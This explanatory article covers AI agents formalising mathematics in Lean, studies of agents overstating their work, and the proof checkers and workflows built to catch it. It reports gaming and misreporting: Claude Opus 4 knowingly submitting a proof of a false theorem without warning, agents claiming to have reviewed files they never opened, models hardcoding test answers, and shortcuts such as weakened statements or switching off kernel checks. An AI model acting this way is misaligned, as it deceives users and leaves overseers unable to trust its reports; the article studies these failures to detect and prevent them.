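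6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²))).

The model noticed that the theorem fails when all three numbers are −1, because the left side is then 18 and the right side is 0. It considered telling the user about the counterexample, using `sorry`, or adding a comment that the theorem appeared to be false. But it reasoned that "the user might not like having comments" and returned a plausible-looking proof attempt with no warning.

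This proof could not have fooled anyone who ran it, because Lean rejects proofs of false statements unless the kernel has a bug. Lean users discussed the transcript in *System card*, a thread that Taucher started in 2025. One of them asked the others to imagine a later model that knew how to fool the checker. Ramana Kumar's exploit of July 2026 shows that the checker can be fooled, at least until someone fixes the bug.

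### How often do final messages overstate the work?

The transcript is a single example that Anthropic picked from a review of training runs, so rates have to come from other kinds of work. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 scientific workflows, none of which involved formal proofs. In one workflow, the agent has to use 18 microscope images to measure how quickly cells close a wound, and deliver a script, two tables, two plots and a report. A run passes only if it meets every requirement.

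Ten models attempted the tasks in Claude Code, for a total of 970 runs. Of these, 849 failed, and 641 of the failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that contained words for completion. Only 13 ended with a message that the work was still in progress. Among the 121 runs that passed, about 109 used words for completion. Such words were therefore almost no evidence of success, since about 15% of the runs that ended with them passed, compared with 12% of all runs.

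A run that misses one requirement counts as a failure, so some of these reports may be honest mistakes by agents that had nearly finished. But even among runs that scored below 50 out of 100, 61% ended with a message that used words such as those for finished work. The researchers searched only for wording, so they may have counted some messages that went on to mention a gap.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., September 2026) avoided this problem by comparing each final message with the record of what the agent had done. The study tested twelve models on five tasks that required reading a collection of files, including one that involved vetting a set of mathematical proofs before sign-off. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

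Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. This is what they told the user in those cases:

| Final message after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have covered everything | 409 | 53% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 28% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 20% |

The share of misleading messages (the first two rows combined) ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. These rates don't carry over directly to other work, because the tasks were unusually demanding and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the messages.

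The agents in this test reviewed proofs rather than writing them, but many formalisation projects use agents as reviewers, so a false claim to have read everything can let an error through. Agents that made this false claim missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

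*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them. About 69% of them overstated the success of the task. One agent reported that it had fixed a database's setup, although its code threw away all the database commands. The collection can't show how common false reports are, because it leaves out every claim that nobody challenged.

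Developers now test their models for false claims of success. Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", as Smyth and colleagues note, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours it found in coding. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's blog post, Anthropic measured dishonest summaries of code at 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete file reviews. A model's honesty evidently depends a lot on the task, and nobody seems to have measured it on a large set of Lean projects.

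### What could cause false reports?

At least four explanations are plausible, and more than one may apply to the same run. For each, the table gives an observation that would favour it over the others.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Training or instructions reward apparent success | Agents admit gaps more often once an honest partial report earns as much as a finished-looking one, even though the task is the same |
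| The agent has an unclear idea of what counts as done | False claims mostly disappear once the task spells out the standard, such as "no hypotheses that the source doesn't make" |
| The agent has lost track of earlier work | Reports get less accurate as runs get longer, and improve if the agent rereads its own records first |
| The agent has misunderstood the mathematics | When someone asks about the faulty step, the agent defends it with an argument, and some of its mistakes make finished work look unfinished |

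The explanation based on training has the most evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader that sees only the final message may give a higher score to a confident summary than to an honest account of what is missing. Smyth and colleagues use the term *specification gaming* for cases where a model learns to make false claims because they score well. They also discuss *goal misgeneralisation*. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, then training never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks. Training records could help decide between the two, because specification gaming requires that false claims earned rewards.

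OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. But the three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete file reviews. Either the remedy doesn't carry over to that kind of task, or something besides the graders contributes to false reports.

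Lean checks proofs more strictly than a person who skims a summary, because a confident tone doesn't help code compile. But if training rewards only code that compiles and the theorem is false, an honest "this is false" and a bogus proof both earn nothing, so training gives the model no reason to prefer the honest answer. Anthropic doesn't say how it scored Claude Opus 4's attempt, so it's unclear whether this happened in that case. The incentive is worse when the agent also writes the theorem statement, because a proof of a weakened theorem compiles and earns the full reward.

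Instructions also affect how often models cheat. The system card that Taucher quotes reports that simple prompts could "dramatically reduce" the tendency of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to cheat on coding tests, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. Taucher found no examples of these prompts in the card. If a prompt can change the behaviour, the model was already able to do better. Instructions can also encourage dishonesty. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt telling it to assert claims it knew to be false.

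A more innocent explanation is that the standard for finished work is unclear. Even the researchers in Lu's project at first counted a task as finished when its theorem compiled, so it is hard to blame an agent for doing the same. Words like "final" are also ambiguous. In *Formalizing a ring theorem with Lean 4 and Claude*, Cook asked Claude for a proof and pasted in error messages until the code compiled. A comment at the top of the file calls it "v11 — final", though five placeholders remain. The label could mean that the proof is finished, or only that this was the last of eleven versions.

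This explanation fits the cases where agents didn't mention a gap, but it can't account for an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened, because that claim is false by any standard. In the file reviews, Grok-4.6 didn't mention the gap in 66% of its incomplete runs and explicitly claimed full coverage in 10%. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 2% and 74%. A single explanation may not fit both models.

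Agents can also lose track of what they have done. In long projects they often work from notes, because the full history doesn't fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). Context decay was a problem in AutoformBot, a formalisation system described in a later section. But agents also made false claims in Smyth and colleagues' tests, where the files fitted into every model's context window.

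Information can also get lost between agents, because an agent that delegates work may see only summaries of it. Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation. Agents that had to delegate covered more files, but when the review was still incomplete, they misled the user in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Delegation made misleading reports more common for the Claude models. The GPT models' rate was already close to 100% without delegation, so it could hardly rise.

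Finally, the agent may be wrong about the mathematics. This happened during the Fermat project in August 2026, according to excerpts that Anthropic published from Claude's reasoning. One agent had approved a lemma partly because it thought it could cancel multiplication by a number r, so that rF = rG would imply F = G. This was wrong for the maps in the lemma. Similarly, on a 12-hour clock, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. The agent had marked the claim as "true on its own". When another agent objected, the first agent rechecked the argument, found its mistake and wrote, "Own-miss. I must post a correction promptly".

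The excerpt gives no sign that the agent had doubts when it approved the lemma. Some of Claude's other misjudgements in that project were too pessimistic. Another agent had estimated that one step would take "weeks", but it took two hours and sixteen minutes. We would expect fewer errors of that kind if agents were always trying to appear successful, though a pessimistic forecast is not quite the same as a pessimistic report.

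The explanation probably depends on the type of gap. An agent that types `sorry`, or names a hypothesis `h_norm_obligation`, has enough information to report the gap. If its final message doesn't mention the gap, rewards or an unclear standard are more likely causes than a misunderstanding. But an agent can easily use a definition like Miller's `⊤` without noticing that it no longer means "smooth". None of the studies above varied the rewards or instructions for Lean proofs, so this is a guess.

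### When agents disclose the gaps

Agents sometimes disclose what is missing. In *Formally proving a calculation with Claude and Lean* (June 2026), Cook asked Claude to formalise six lines of calculus about planetary orbits. He gave it no help except error messages, and the code compiled after eight rounds. The file ends with a "summary of proof obligations", in which Claude lists all five axioms it added and all four placeholders, with a note on how to remove each placeholder. The comment at the top still calls the file a "formal proof", though the summary shows that the proof is incomplete.

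The list is complete, but its description of the axioms is wrong. They concern a function E that solves Kepler's equation, M = E − e·sin E, where e measures how elongated an orbit is. Claude describes them as standard consequences of a well-known theorem. That is true when e is at least 0 and less than 1, but the axioms cover every real number e, and for e = 1 they contradict each other:

- One axiom sets E to 0 when M is 0.
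- Another gives the slope of E at that point as 1/(1 − cos 0), which is 1/0. Lean evaluates this as 0.
- If E has slope 0 there, then E − sin E also has slope 0.
- But a third axiom makes E − sin E equal to M, which has slope 1.

This proves 0 = 1, so the main theorem would be untrustworthy even with the four placeholders filled in. Claude disclosed every gap it knew about and apparently missed this one, which suggests it made a mathematical mistake and wasn't trying to look successful.

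Agents can also point out other people's errors. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company's agent solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench and found 28 whose Lean statements didn't match the original English. The agent proposed corrections, people at the company checked them by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28.

Aleph was in a better position than Claude Opus 4 had been with the false inequality, because it could compare the formal statements with the English text and propose corrections. Where a statement was false, reporting the error may also have been the quickest way to a perfect score, but not where an error had made the problem easier. Logical Intelligence doesn't say how many of the 28 errors were of each kind, or whether Aleph missed any others.

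The Fermat excerpts show agents being careful when they could easily have exaggerated. At 10:01 pm on 17 August, the platform that coordinated the work marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. One agent called it a "historic moment (modulo re-check)", and another decided to double-check before reporting anything. When a team member asked in the chat whether the whole theorem was now formalised, an agent reasoned that its reply needed a precise caveat "to prevent over-claiming to colleagues".

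The agent replied that each of about 30,000 statements had a machine-checked proof, but that the platform, Prove2Me, had checked them one at a time, each against the statements it relied on. Nobody had yet rebuilt the whole project from source. Until someone did, the agent wrote, the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The later checks confirmed the result.

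This is evidence that Claude can report its progress accurately, but not of how often it does. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and they cover only a few moments from eleven days of work by many agents. The circumstances also favoured honesty, because the team had already planned the recheck and would have found any exaggeration the next morning.

### What an honest completion report would contain

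The reply about Fermat's Last Theorem is a good model. It told the team what the theorem was, what the proof assumed, what the platform had checked, and which checks were still to come. For a formalised paper or book, a report should cover at least these points:

- What each main theorem states in plain language, and every way in which it differs from the source, including added hypotheses, missing cases and looser bounds.
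- All placeholders and non-standard axioms that the main theorems depend on, even through other lemmas, with the exact conditions under which each axiom is supposed to hold.
- Assumptions inside classes or structures.
- Any definitions, lemmas or theorems from the source that the code leaves out.
- Which checks someone has run, on which version of the code, and who or what has compared the statements with the source.

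For the version of `four_primes` with the extra hypothesis, the report could be short:

> The theorem `four_primes` states that every even number above 8 is the sum of four primes if every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott proved this condition in 2013, but this project contains no formal proof of it. The theorem takes the condition as the hypothesis `h`, so `#print axioms` does not list it. The project compiles without placeholders and uses only the three standard axioms. Nobody has compared the formal statements with the source yet.

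A reader can check almost every sentence of this against the code in a few minutes. "The formalisation is complete" is much harder to check, because it doesn't specify what the agent has finished or by what standard. A reader can't use the code to check claims about what the agent did, such as "I compared every statement with the book". Smyth and colleagues recommend comparing such claims with the full record of the agent's actions.

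An agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. If Claude Code had written a report on Miller's project before Miller looked at the test functions, it could have listed every axiom and placeholder correctly and still presented an empty theorem as finished. The sentence about who has compared the statements with the source is therefore useful because it tells readers whether they would be the first to check.

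## What do automatic checks catch?

An agent's report may list the checks run on the code, but the list only helps readers who know what each check can find. A clean build, a word search and the axiom list can reveal missing steps. Replaying the proof in one or more kernels can reveal faults in Lean itself. People use a tool called Comparator to compare the theorem with anything outside the submitted code.

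The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks depending on who wrote a proof. It calls a proof attempt *honest* if its author wants a valid proof, however many mistakes the code contains, and *malicious* if the code goes out of its way to mislead people or exploit a bug. According to the reference, the blue check marks in the editor are sufficient for everyday honest work, but it recommends Comparator for malicious proofs and unreviewed AI-generated ones.

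### Builds, word searches and axiom lists

The simplest check is to build the project and look for errors and warnings. A placeholder causes only a warning, so people who want a strict check set Lean to treat warnings as errors. A project can also build cleanly when a proof fails, if none of its other files import the file containing that proof. The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore include checking that the build compiles the file with the main theorem.

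Some people also search the code for forbidden words. Hatfield (2026) did this for AI-generated solutions to a collection of 297 problems, rejecting any proof that contained one of 19 words, including `sorry` and `native_decide`. The remaining proofs had to build without warnings and pass an axiom check. By February 2026, only Gemini 3 Flash's solution to Green's Problem 24 had passed. The mathematician Johan Commelin replied that Comparator was the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs.

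A word search can miss a keyword that the code assembles during compilation, or a placeholder that `apply?` leaves behind. The axiom list normally shows both, but code written to cheat can interfere with the list too. Lean files may contain programs that run during compilation, a technique called *metaprogramming*. Lean needs this because tactics are programs of this kind, but such a program can also change what a keyword does. *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) mentions an exploit that made `#print axioms` report no axioms for a proof that used some. Rute (2025) called for a stronger checker in May of that year and proposed that it not rely on this command at all, because the command is part of Lean's user interface and may have bugs.

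### Replaying the proof

After a build, Lean stores the finished theorems in compiled files. A program that runs during the build can add a theorem to these files without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker runs the stored definitions and proofs through the kernel again. This catches theorems that skipped the kernel, whether because of a bug in Lean's bookkeeping or because someone intended it.

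Lean's developers recommend running lean4checker routinely, but it has limits. It relies on the compiled files having the correct format, and an attacker could tamper with them. It replays only what the build stored, so it can pass a project that is missing its main theorem. It also doesn't reject placeholders or extra axioms, because the kernel accepts any axiom by design.

If the kernel itself has a bug, replaying the proof in the same kernel won't expose it, but an independently written kernel may reject the proof. Lean now comes with four alternatives to its official kernel, including nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and two formally verified kernels. In November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of each other. It tests them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel and nanoda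 accepted none, but their developers know the tests and can fix any bugs they reveal, so a good score is weak evidence that a kernel has no undiscovered bugs.

Different kernels all check the same formal statement, so they would all accept the version of `four_primes` that assumes Helfgott's theorem.

### How Comparator works

Comparator is the work of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. It was meant for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve olympiad problems and their builders have a reason to look for loopholes. It needs two files and a few settings. Suppose someone wants an agent to prove that every even number above 8 is the sum of four primes. They first write a *reference file* with the statement and no proof:

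```
import Mathlib

theorem four_primes (n : ℕ) (hn : 8 < n) (heven : Even n) :
    ∃ p q r s : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ r.Prime ∧ s.Prime ∧
      n = p + q + r + s := by
  sorry
```

The agent returns a *submitted file* that contains the same theorem with a proof, along with any lemmas the proof needs. The settings name the two files, the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms. In the format that Reservoir's *Comparator* documents, they look like this:

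```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["four_primes"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"]
}
```

Comparator then works through these steps:

1. It builds both files in a *sandbox*, which limits what programs inside them can do to the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the results as plain data, so it never has to load a compiled file that an attacker may have prepared.
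3. It looks up `four_primes` in both files and compares the two statements, including every definition they depend on, directly or indirectly.
4. It checks that the submitted proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It replays the submitted code through Lean's kernel. With the option `--paranoid`, which Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs, it uses several other kernels as well.

All four earlier ways around Helfgott's theorem would fail. The proofs that use a placeholder or an axiom depend on something that isn't on the permitted list, and the statements that add an extra hypothesis or a class don't match the reference.

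The match has to be exact. Henrik Böving, who wrote Comparator, explained in the discussion with Rute that the comparison is syntactic, so Comparator would reject a submission that wrote `n > 8` for `8 < n`. This may annoy honest authors, but it leaves no room for argument about whether two statements are close enough. Anthropic reports that agents on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which covers only sufficiently large odd numbers. An agent could use that theorem to prove that every *sufficiently large* even number is the sum of four primes and present the result as `four_primes`, but Comparator would reject the weaker statement.

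Comparing definitions matters just as much. In 2023 a Lean user posted a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a separate line of code makes every power equal to 1. The theorem looks right, but aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ now means 1 + 1 ≠ 1. In a large project that line could be in any of hundreds of files. Comparator would detect that the two statements use different definitions of a power.

An older tool, SafeVerify, also compares a submission with a reference, checks the axioms and replays the proof. It works on compiled files, which Comparator avoids loading. When Rute described it in October 2025, it couldn't handle projects with several files or permit custom axioms. Böving pointed out that lean4checker serves a different purpose because it has no reference file.

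### What if the reference is wrong?

Comparator can't find a mistake in the reference file, because it takes that file as the definition of the task. This is how Karazoupis's misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture could pass. Böving's design assumes that people can trust the reference "under all circumstances". Rute doubted this would often be true. He expected many references to contain mistakes, and pointed out that people often have to judge a proof when nobody has written a reference in advance.

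One could extract a reference from the finished code by collecting the main theorem and the definitions it uses. This can save a great deal of reading, but Böving called doing it automatically from an AI's code an easy trap. If the agent added a hypothesis, the extracted reference will include it too, so the two will match. For theorems that are easy to state, Rute suggested writing the statement again independently and using the agent's theorem to prove it. If the agent's theorem is too weak, that proof will fail.

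lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* separates these jobs. Its organisers carefully review each new problem before they add it, and Comparator alone decides whether a solution counts. This works because many solvers attempt the same problem, so one review of the statement serves all of them. A person who formalises a single research paper gets no such saving.

Comparator can guarantee even less when a problem requires the solver to supply a definition. Suppose the task is to decide whether a conjecture is true. The reference file leaves a statement called `Answer` open and requires a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to `Answer`. The author expects the solver to define `Answer` as `True` or `False`. But a solver can define it as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof a single step. Comparator accepts this because the definition has the right name and type. Its documentation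 therefore recommends that another verifier, possibly a person, always check such definitions.

Thorough checks may also be too slow to use in training. In October 2025, Böving checked a proof about an Erdős problem in about 20 seconds on one processor core, including the time to recheck all of Mathlib. That is fast for a final check, but he guessed that training a model would require a second or less per proof. Developers are therefore likely to train on weaker checks. Rute worried that models would then learn to exploit weaknesses in Lean without anyone noticing. For example, a model whose proof fails in the kernel might learn to switch the kernel off.

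### Shortcuts and the checks that catch them

The table assumes that the reference is correct and contains all the definitions in the statement. An "undeclared axiom" is an extra axiom that the agent doesn't mention in its report.

| Shortcut | Clean build | Word search | Axiom list | Replay in one or more kernels | Comparator | Without a reference, does someone have to read the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
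| Placeholder | if warnings count as errors | usually | yes | no | yes | no |
| Undeclared axiom | no | usually | yes | no | yes | only to judge the axiom |
| Altered statement | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Added hypothesis | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Emptied definition | no | no | no | no | yes | yes, and the definition |
| Vacuous condition | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Theorem that skipped the kernel | no | sometimes | no | yes | yes | no |

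Comparator succeeds in the four rows from "Altered statement" to "Vacuous condition" only because someone has already read the reference statement carefully. If the reference has a vacuous condition, like the CombiBench problem about periodic words, Comparator will certify a proof of a theorem with no content.

Replay fails in every row but the last because it addresses a different risk, namely code that gets a false theorem past Lean.

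### Thirteen million lines, one statement

Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, shows how much these checks can achieve under good conditions. According to Anthropic, the version it checked in August contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. It has no placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator and nanoda both accepted it, and Comparator confirmed that its main theorem matches Mathlib's statement.

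A reference file for this theorem can be very short:

```
import Mathlib

theorem flt : FermatLastTheorem := by
  sorry
```

Mathlib's `FermatLastTheorem` states Fermat's claim for nonzero a, b and c. People wrote and reviewed this definition before the agents started. It uses only natural numbers, addition, powers and inequalities, so anyone who knows a little Lean can read it in a few minutes.

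That settles what the agents proved. Their code defines many complicated objects, such as modular curves and Galois representations, but the final theorem doesn't mention them. A bad definition of one could not have changed what the theorem states, though it could have stopped the agents from finishing the proof.

However, the match covers only the final theorem. The code also contains versions of deep results by Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell, but it proves them only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. On the seventh day, one agent noticed that a lemma about Galois representations might be vacuous for some values of a parameter. This does not invalidate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but someone who wants to use one of these results in another project still has to read its statement and the definitions behind it.

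A proof of this size could also hide an exploit of a bug in Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who compiled the code himself, looked for signs of cheating and considers a hack extremely unlikely. He also reported that OpenAI's models had found no soundness problems in the version of Lean that the proof uses. This evidence, together with the two kernels and the amount of relevant mathematics in the code, makes a hidden exploit implausible.

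Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, the main theorems of most research papers are about objects that Mathlib doesn't contain, and sometimes about objects that the paper itself introduces. Someone then has to define these objects in the reference file and compare the definitions with the paper. For Butcher's book, this would mean defining elementary weights, reducible methods and much else that the agents got partly wrong. If the agent writes the reference file, Comparator shows only that the agent proved the statement it chose.

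### The flaws of summer 2026

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released four versions that fixed *soundness bugs*, errors that can make the kernel accept a false theorem. In the best-known bug, which was behind Ramana Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the kernel failed to check one part of the definitions of *nested inductive types*. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. The type is nested if those members can sit inside another structure, as when each branch of a tree carries a list of smaller trees.

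In his postmortem, de Moura calls this an error in the program, not in Lean's logic. The bug was reachable only through metaprogramming, because Lean's normal processing of source code would have caught the faulty definition before it reached the kernel. The kernel should still have rejected the definition, because it exists so that users don't have to trust the rest of Lean. The bug also affected people who used Comparator with Lean's official kernel alone, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because its developers had carried over that part of the official kernel.

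The release notes for the other three versions record more bugs, most of them found with AI:

- *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect Comparator.
- *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* fixed several bugs that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. One of them affected users of Comparator, but nanoda caught them all.
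- *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* fixed, among other things, a bug that allowed a false proof which nanoda accepted too.

De Moura had argued that independent kernels still work, since Kumar's exploit needed two unrelated bugs in two programs. The last bug on the list weakens this argument somewhat, because people who write kernels for the same logic may make the same mistakes, and they sometimes copy each other's code, as with lean4lean. It is still much harder to get a bad proof past five kernels than past one, and Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected the proof that nanoda accepted.

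They have also made the public website for Comparator run nanoda by default and update it daily, made the kernel check more of its own intermediate results, and added the exploit as a test in the Lean Kernel Arena. Users are safer if they keep both Lean and the additional kernels up to date. Old certificates may also be worth rechecking, since proofs that passed in June 2026 were checked by a kernel with all of these bugs.

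*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a flaw in Lean that the security company Trail of Bits found while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The compiled version of a low-level function for extracting part of a text could give a different result from the function's definition in Lean's logic. This mismatch was not a kernel bug, but it made it possible to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem, in a few lines. It affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch within five days. Both fixes are in version 4.34.0-rc1.

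Only proofs that use *native evaluation*, in which the kernel accepts the results of compiled code without checking them, could exploit this flaw. The editor showed its usual blue marks next to the false proof, but `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom with `_native` in its name. Comparator would reject the proof unless someone had permitted that axiom. Other kernels can't repeat these calculations because they don't have Lean's compiler, so authors who want the strongest checks have to avoid native evaluation, even when it would save a lot of time.

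### A bet on the next false proof

The summer's bugs also led two specialists to make a public $256 bet. One has worked in formal methods and computer security, and the other reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative. They bet on whether, within a year, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but turns out to be flawed, either because of a bug in Lean or because its statement is subtly wrong. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining the proof, and the flaw must take at least 48 hours to find.

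The security specialist expects this to happen. AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean, because it can score proofs automatically, and models trained this way keep learning to cheat. He also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of their kernel bugs in a deliberate search or found some while trying to cheat.

His opponent agrees that AI systems will probably find and exploit more bugs, but thinks people will notice quickly. After Comparator has exported a proof, experts can examine it as plain data without running any of the attacker's code. They can inspect it in many ways, and an exploit that the kernel accepts usually looks wrong in at least one of them. For example, Kumar's faulty definition causes an error if someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. The opponent is more worried about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, and he admits that his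 analysis barely covers wrong statements.

He seems more likely to lose because of a wrong statement than because of a kernel bug. An agent would need a bug that several kernels share, or a separate bug in each, to get a false theorem past them, but it could prove the wrong theorem with just one definition or hypothesis that reviewers misread. Reviewers would have 48 hours, which is not much time to read something like the 10,000 lines behind the Hodge conjecture.

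## Do fixed statements and model reviewers reduce the failures?

Comparator needs a reference statement that somebody has already checked. A project that formalises a whole book needs hundreds of these, and agents usually write them all. Many projects therefore have agents write each formal statement first, with `sorry` in place of its proof, and have a reviewer compare it with the source. Once the reviewer approves the statement, the project *freezes* it so that agents working on the proof can't change it.

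If a project freezes `four_primes` as it appeared in Comparator's reference file, an agent without a proof of Helfgott's theorem can no longer weaken the statement. The agent can still leave a placeholder or declare an axiom, but the axiom list shows both.

Telling agents to leave the statement alone isn't enough, because they sometimes change it by accident, and code that runs during compilation can alter its meaning without altering its text. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method. Before a proving agent starts, and again when it stops, the system computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of every existing statement and definition from the information that reaches Lean's kernel. If a hash has changed, the system rejects the work and lists what the agent has to restore. The check has to cover definitions as well as statements, as the joke proof of Fermat's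 Last Theorem shows.

Freezing a statement also keeps any mistakes in it. Statements that are too weak are especially likely to go uncorrected, because the proving agents finish them early and nobody has a reason to reopen them. The review therefore has to catch most of these mistakes.

### Four workflows

Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the CNRS and Sorbonne University, reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (October 2026) that he and his collaborators formalised several research-level results in two or three weeks. One was the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem about the equations of fluid flow, which took roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines. A Claude Opus 5.5 agent directs the work and has the proof mapped out as a graph of statements. The agents state the main theorems and key lemmas in Lean and freeze these statements. Cheap models then write most of the proofs. Armstrong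 estimates that GPT-6 Luna gets about 80% of its share right, and stronger models fix the rest.

Three research groups have built similar workflows into software. Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026, *LeanFlow*) presented LeanFlow, which comes from EPFL in Lausanne, at a machine-learning workshop. FormaTheoria, the system with the hashes, produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean in about seven months, covering major parts of the classification of finite simple groups. Turing Agent comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities.

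| Workflow | Who writes the statements | Who reviews them | What proving agents may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's | Agents under a directing agent | Claude Sonnet agents do the audits | Anything except the frozen statements |
| LeanFlow | A formalising agent | Separate model reviewers | Proofs and new helper lemmas |
| FormaTheoria | A translating agent | A separate model reviewer | Proofs and new helper lemmas |
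| Turing Agent | A theorem-formalising agent | The same agent | Proofs and intermediate claims, but not the main theorem |

The reviewers in LeanFlow and FormaTheoria start with a *fresh context*, without the writer's earlier conversation. FormaTheoria's reviewer gets the source and the Lean code, but not the writer's reasoning or the findings of earlier reviews. This should help when the writer has misread the source, because a reviewer who sees the argument for a wrong reading may accept it too. In Turing Agent, the agent that wrote the statement also checks it, and a separate agent is used only at the end, to compare the finished proof with the published one.

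Turing Agent makes up for some of this with a check that needs no judgement. When an agent splits a theorem into smaller claims, Lean must first confirm that together they imply the theorem, so a claim too weak to be useful fails at once. But Lean can't check whether a claim matches the paper's meaning, and reviewing every claim would be expensive. According to *Turing Agent*, agents therefore request a review when they are unsure about a new concept or when a reformulated claim might change the scope of the argument. This relies on agents noticing that they are unsure. Miller's faulty test functions would probably not have prompted a request, because `⊤` looked like the usual symbol for "smooth".

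### When an approved statement turns out to be wrong

A system that strictly freezes its statements needs some procedure for correcting them. LeanFlow redrafts statements before they are final. Turing Agent lets its proving agents revise intermediate claims after a review, but keeps the main theorem fixed.

FormaTheoria has the most elaborate procedure. A proving agent can't edit a statement that appears wrong, but it can report a conflict between two results. A separate agent, the Reconciler, then compares both formal statements with both sources. Only the Reconciler may revise approved statements. Its repair should be small and supported by the sources, and all later code that uses the statements must still compile. If it finds no such repair, the problem goes to a person.

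One conflict involved Theorem 12.6 in Thomas Peterfalvi's book on groups of odd order. The Lean version bundled the theorem's conclusions into an object that the theorem then took as an assumption, much like the class `PrimeSums`, so the proof was trivial. Under the workflow's rules, the statement must have passed its review to get that far. The agents discovered the problem when they tried to use the theorem in the proof of 12.16, because they would first have had to prove the conclusions of 12.6.

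The last theorem in a project isn't used in any later proof, so later proofs can't expose a mistake in its statement. Nie and colleagues therefore used Comparator to check the odd order theorem against a separately written statement that uses only notions from Mathlib.

In the parts of the project where the Reconciler made changes, it modified 284 of 10,417 definitions and theorems. Two sections of Peterfalvi's book account for 192 of the 284 changed items. In the first part of the book, the code for these two sections relies most on results from other sections, which suggests that many mismatches only appear when someone combines results. A single mismatch can require several changes, so 284 isn't a count of errors.

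Sometimes the source is wrong. FormaTheoria's proving agents found counterexamples to a formal version of a theorem in Bertram Huppert's textbook on finite groups. They couldn't add a hypothesis to the frozen statement to rule them out, so the system escalated the problem, and a person worked out that the book had put a factor in the wrong condition.

### How AutoformBot works

AutoformBot, a system from Meta, doesn't separate the two stages in the same way. Its workers write statements and proofs, and model reviewers then check both. Rammal, Patel and colleagues applied it to 26 open-access textbooks and sets of lecture notes in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (May 2026). The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.6 for about a week per book, and people sent them at most a few general messages each day.

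The work goes through these steps:

1. An *orchestrator* reads the book and creates tasks, each for one statement or one repair. If theorem B uses definition A, the task for B waits for the task for A. The orchestrator never writes Lean.
2. *Workers* carry out the tasks, each in its own copy of the project. Several workers can race on one task, and the first to pass all the checks wins.
3. A *reviewer* compares the new code with the book and either approves it or rejects it with specific comments.
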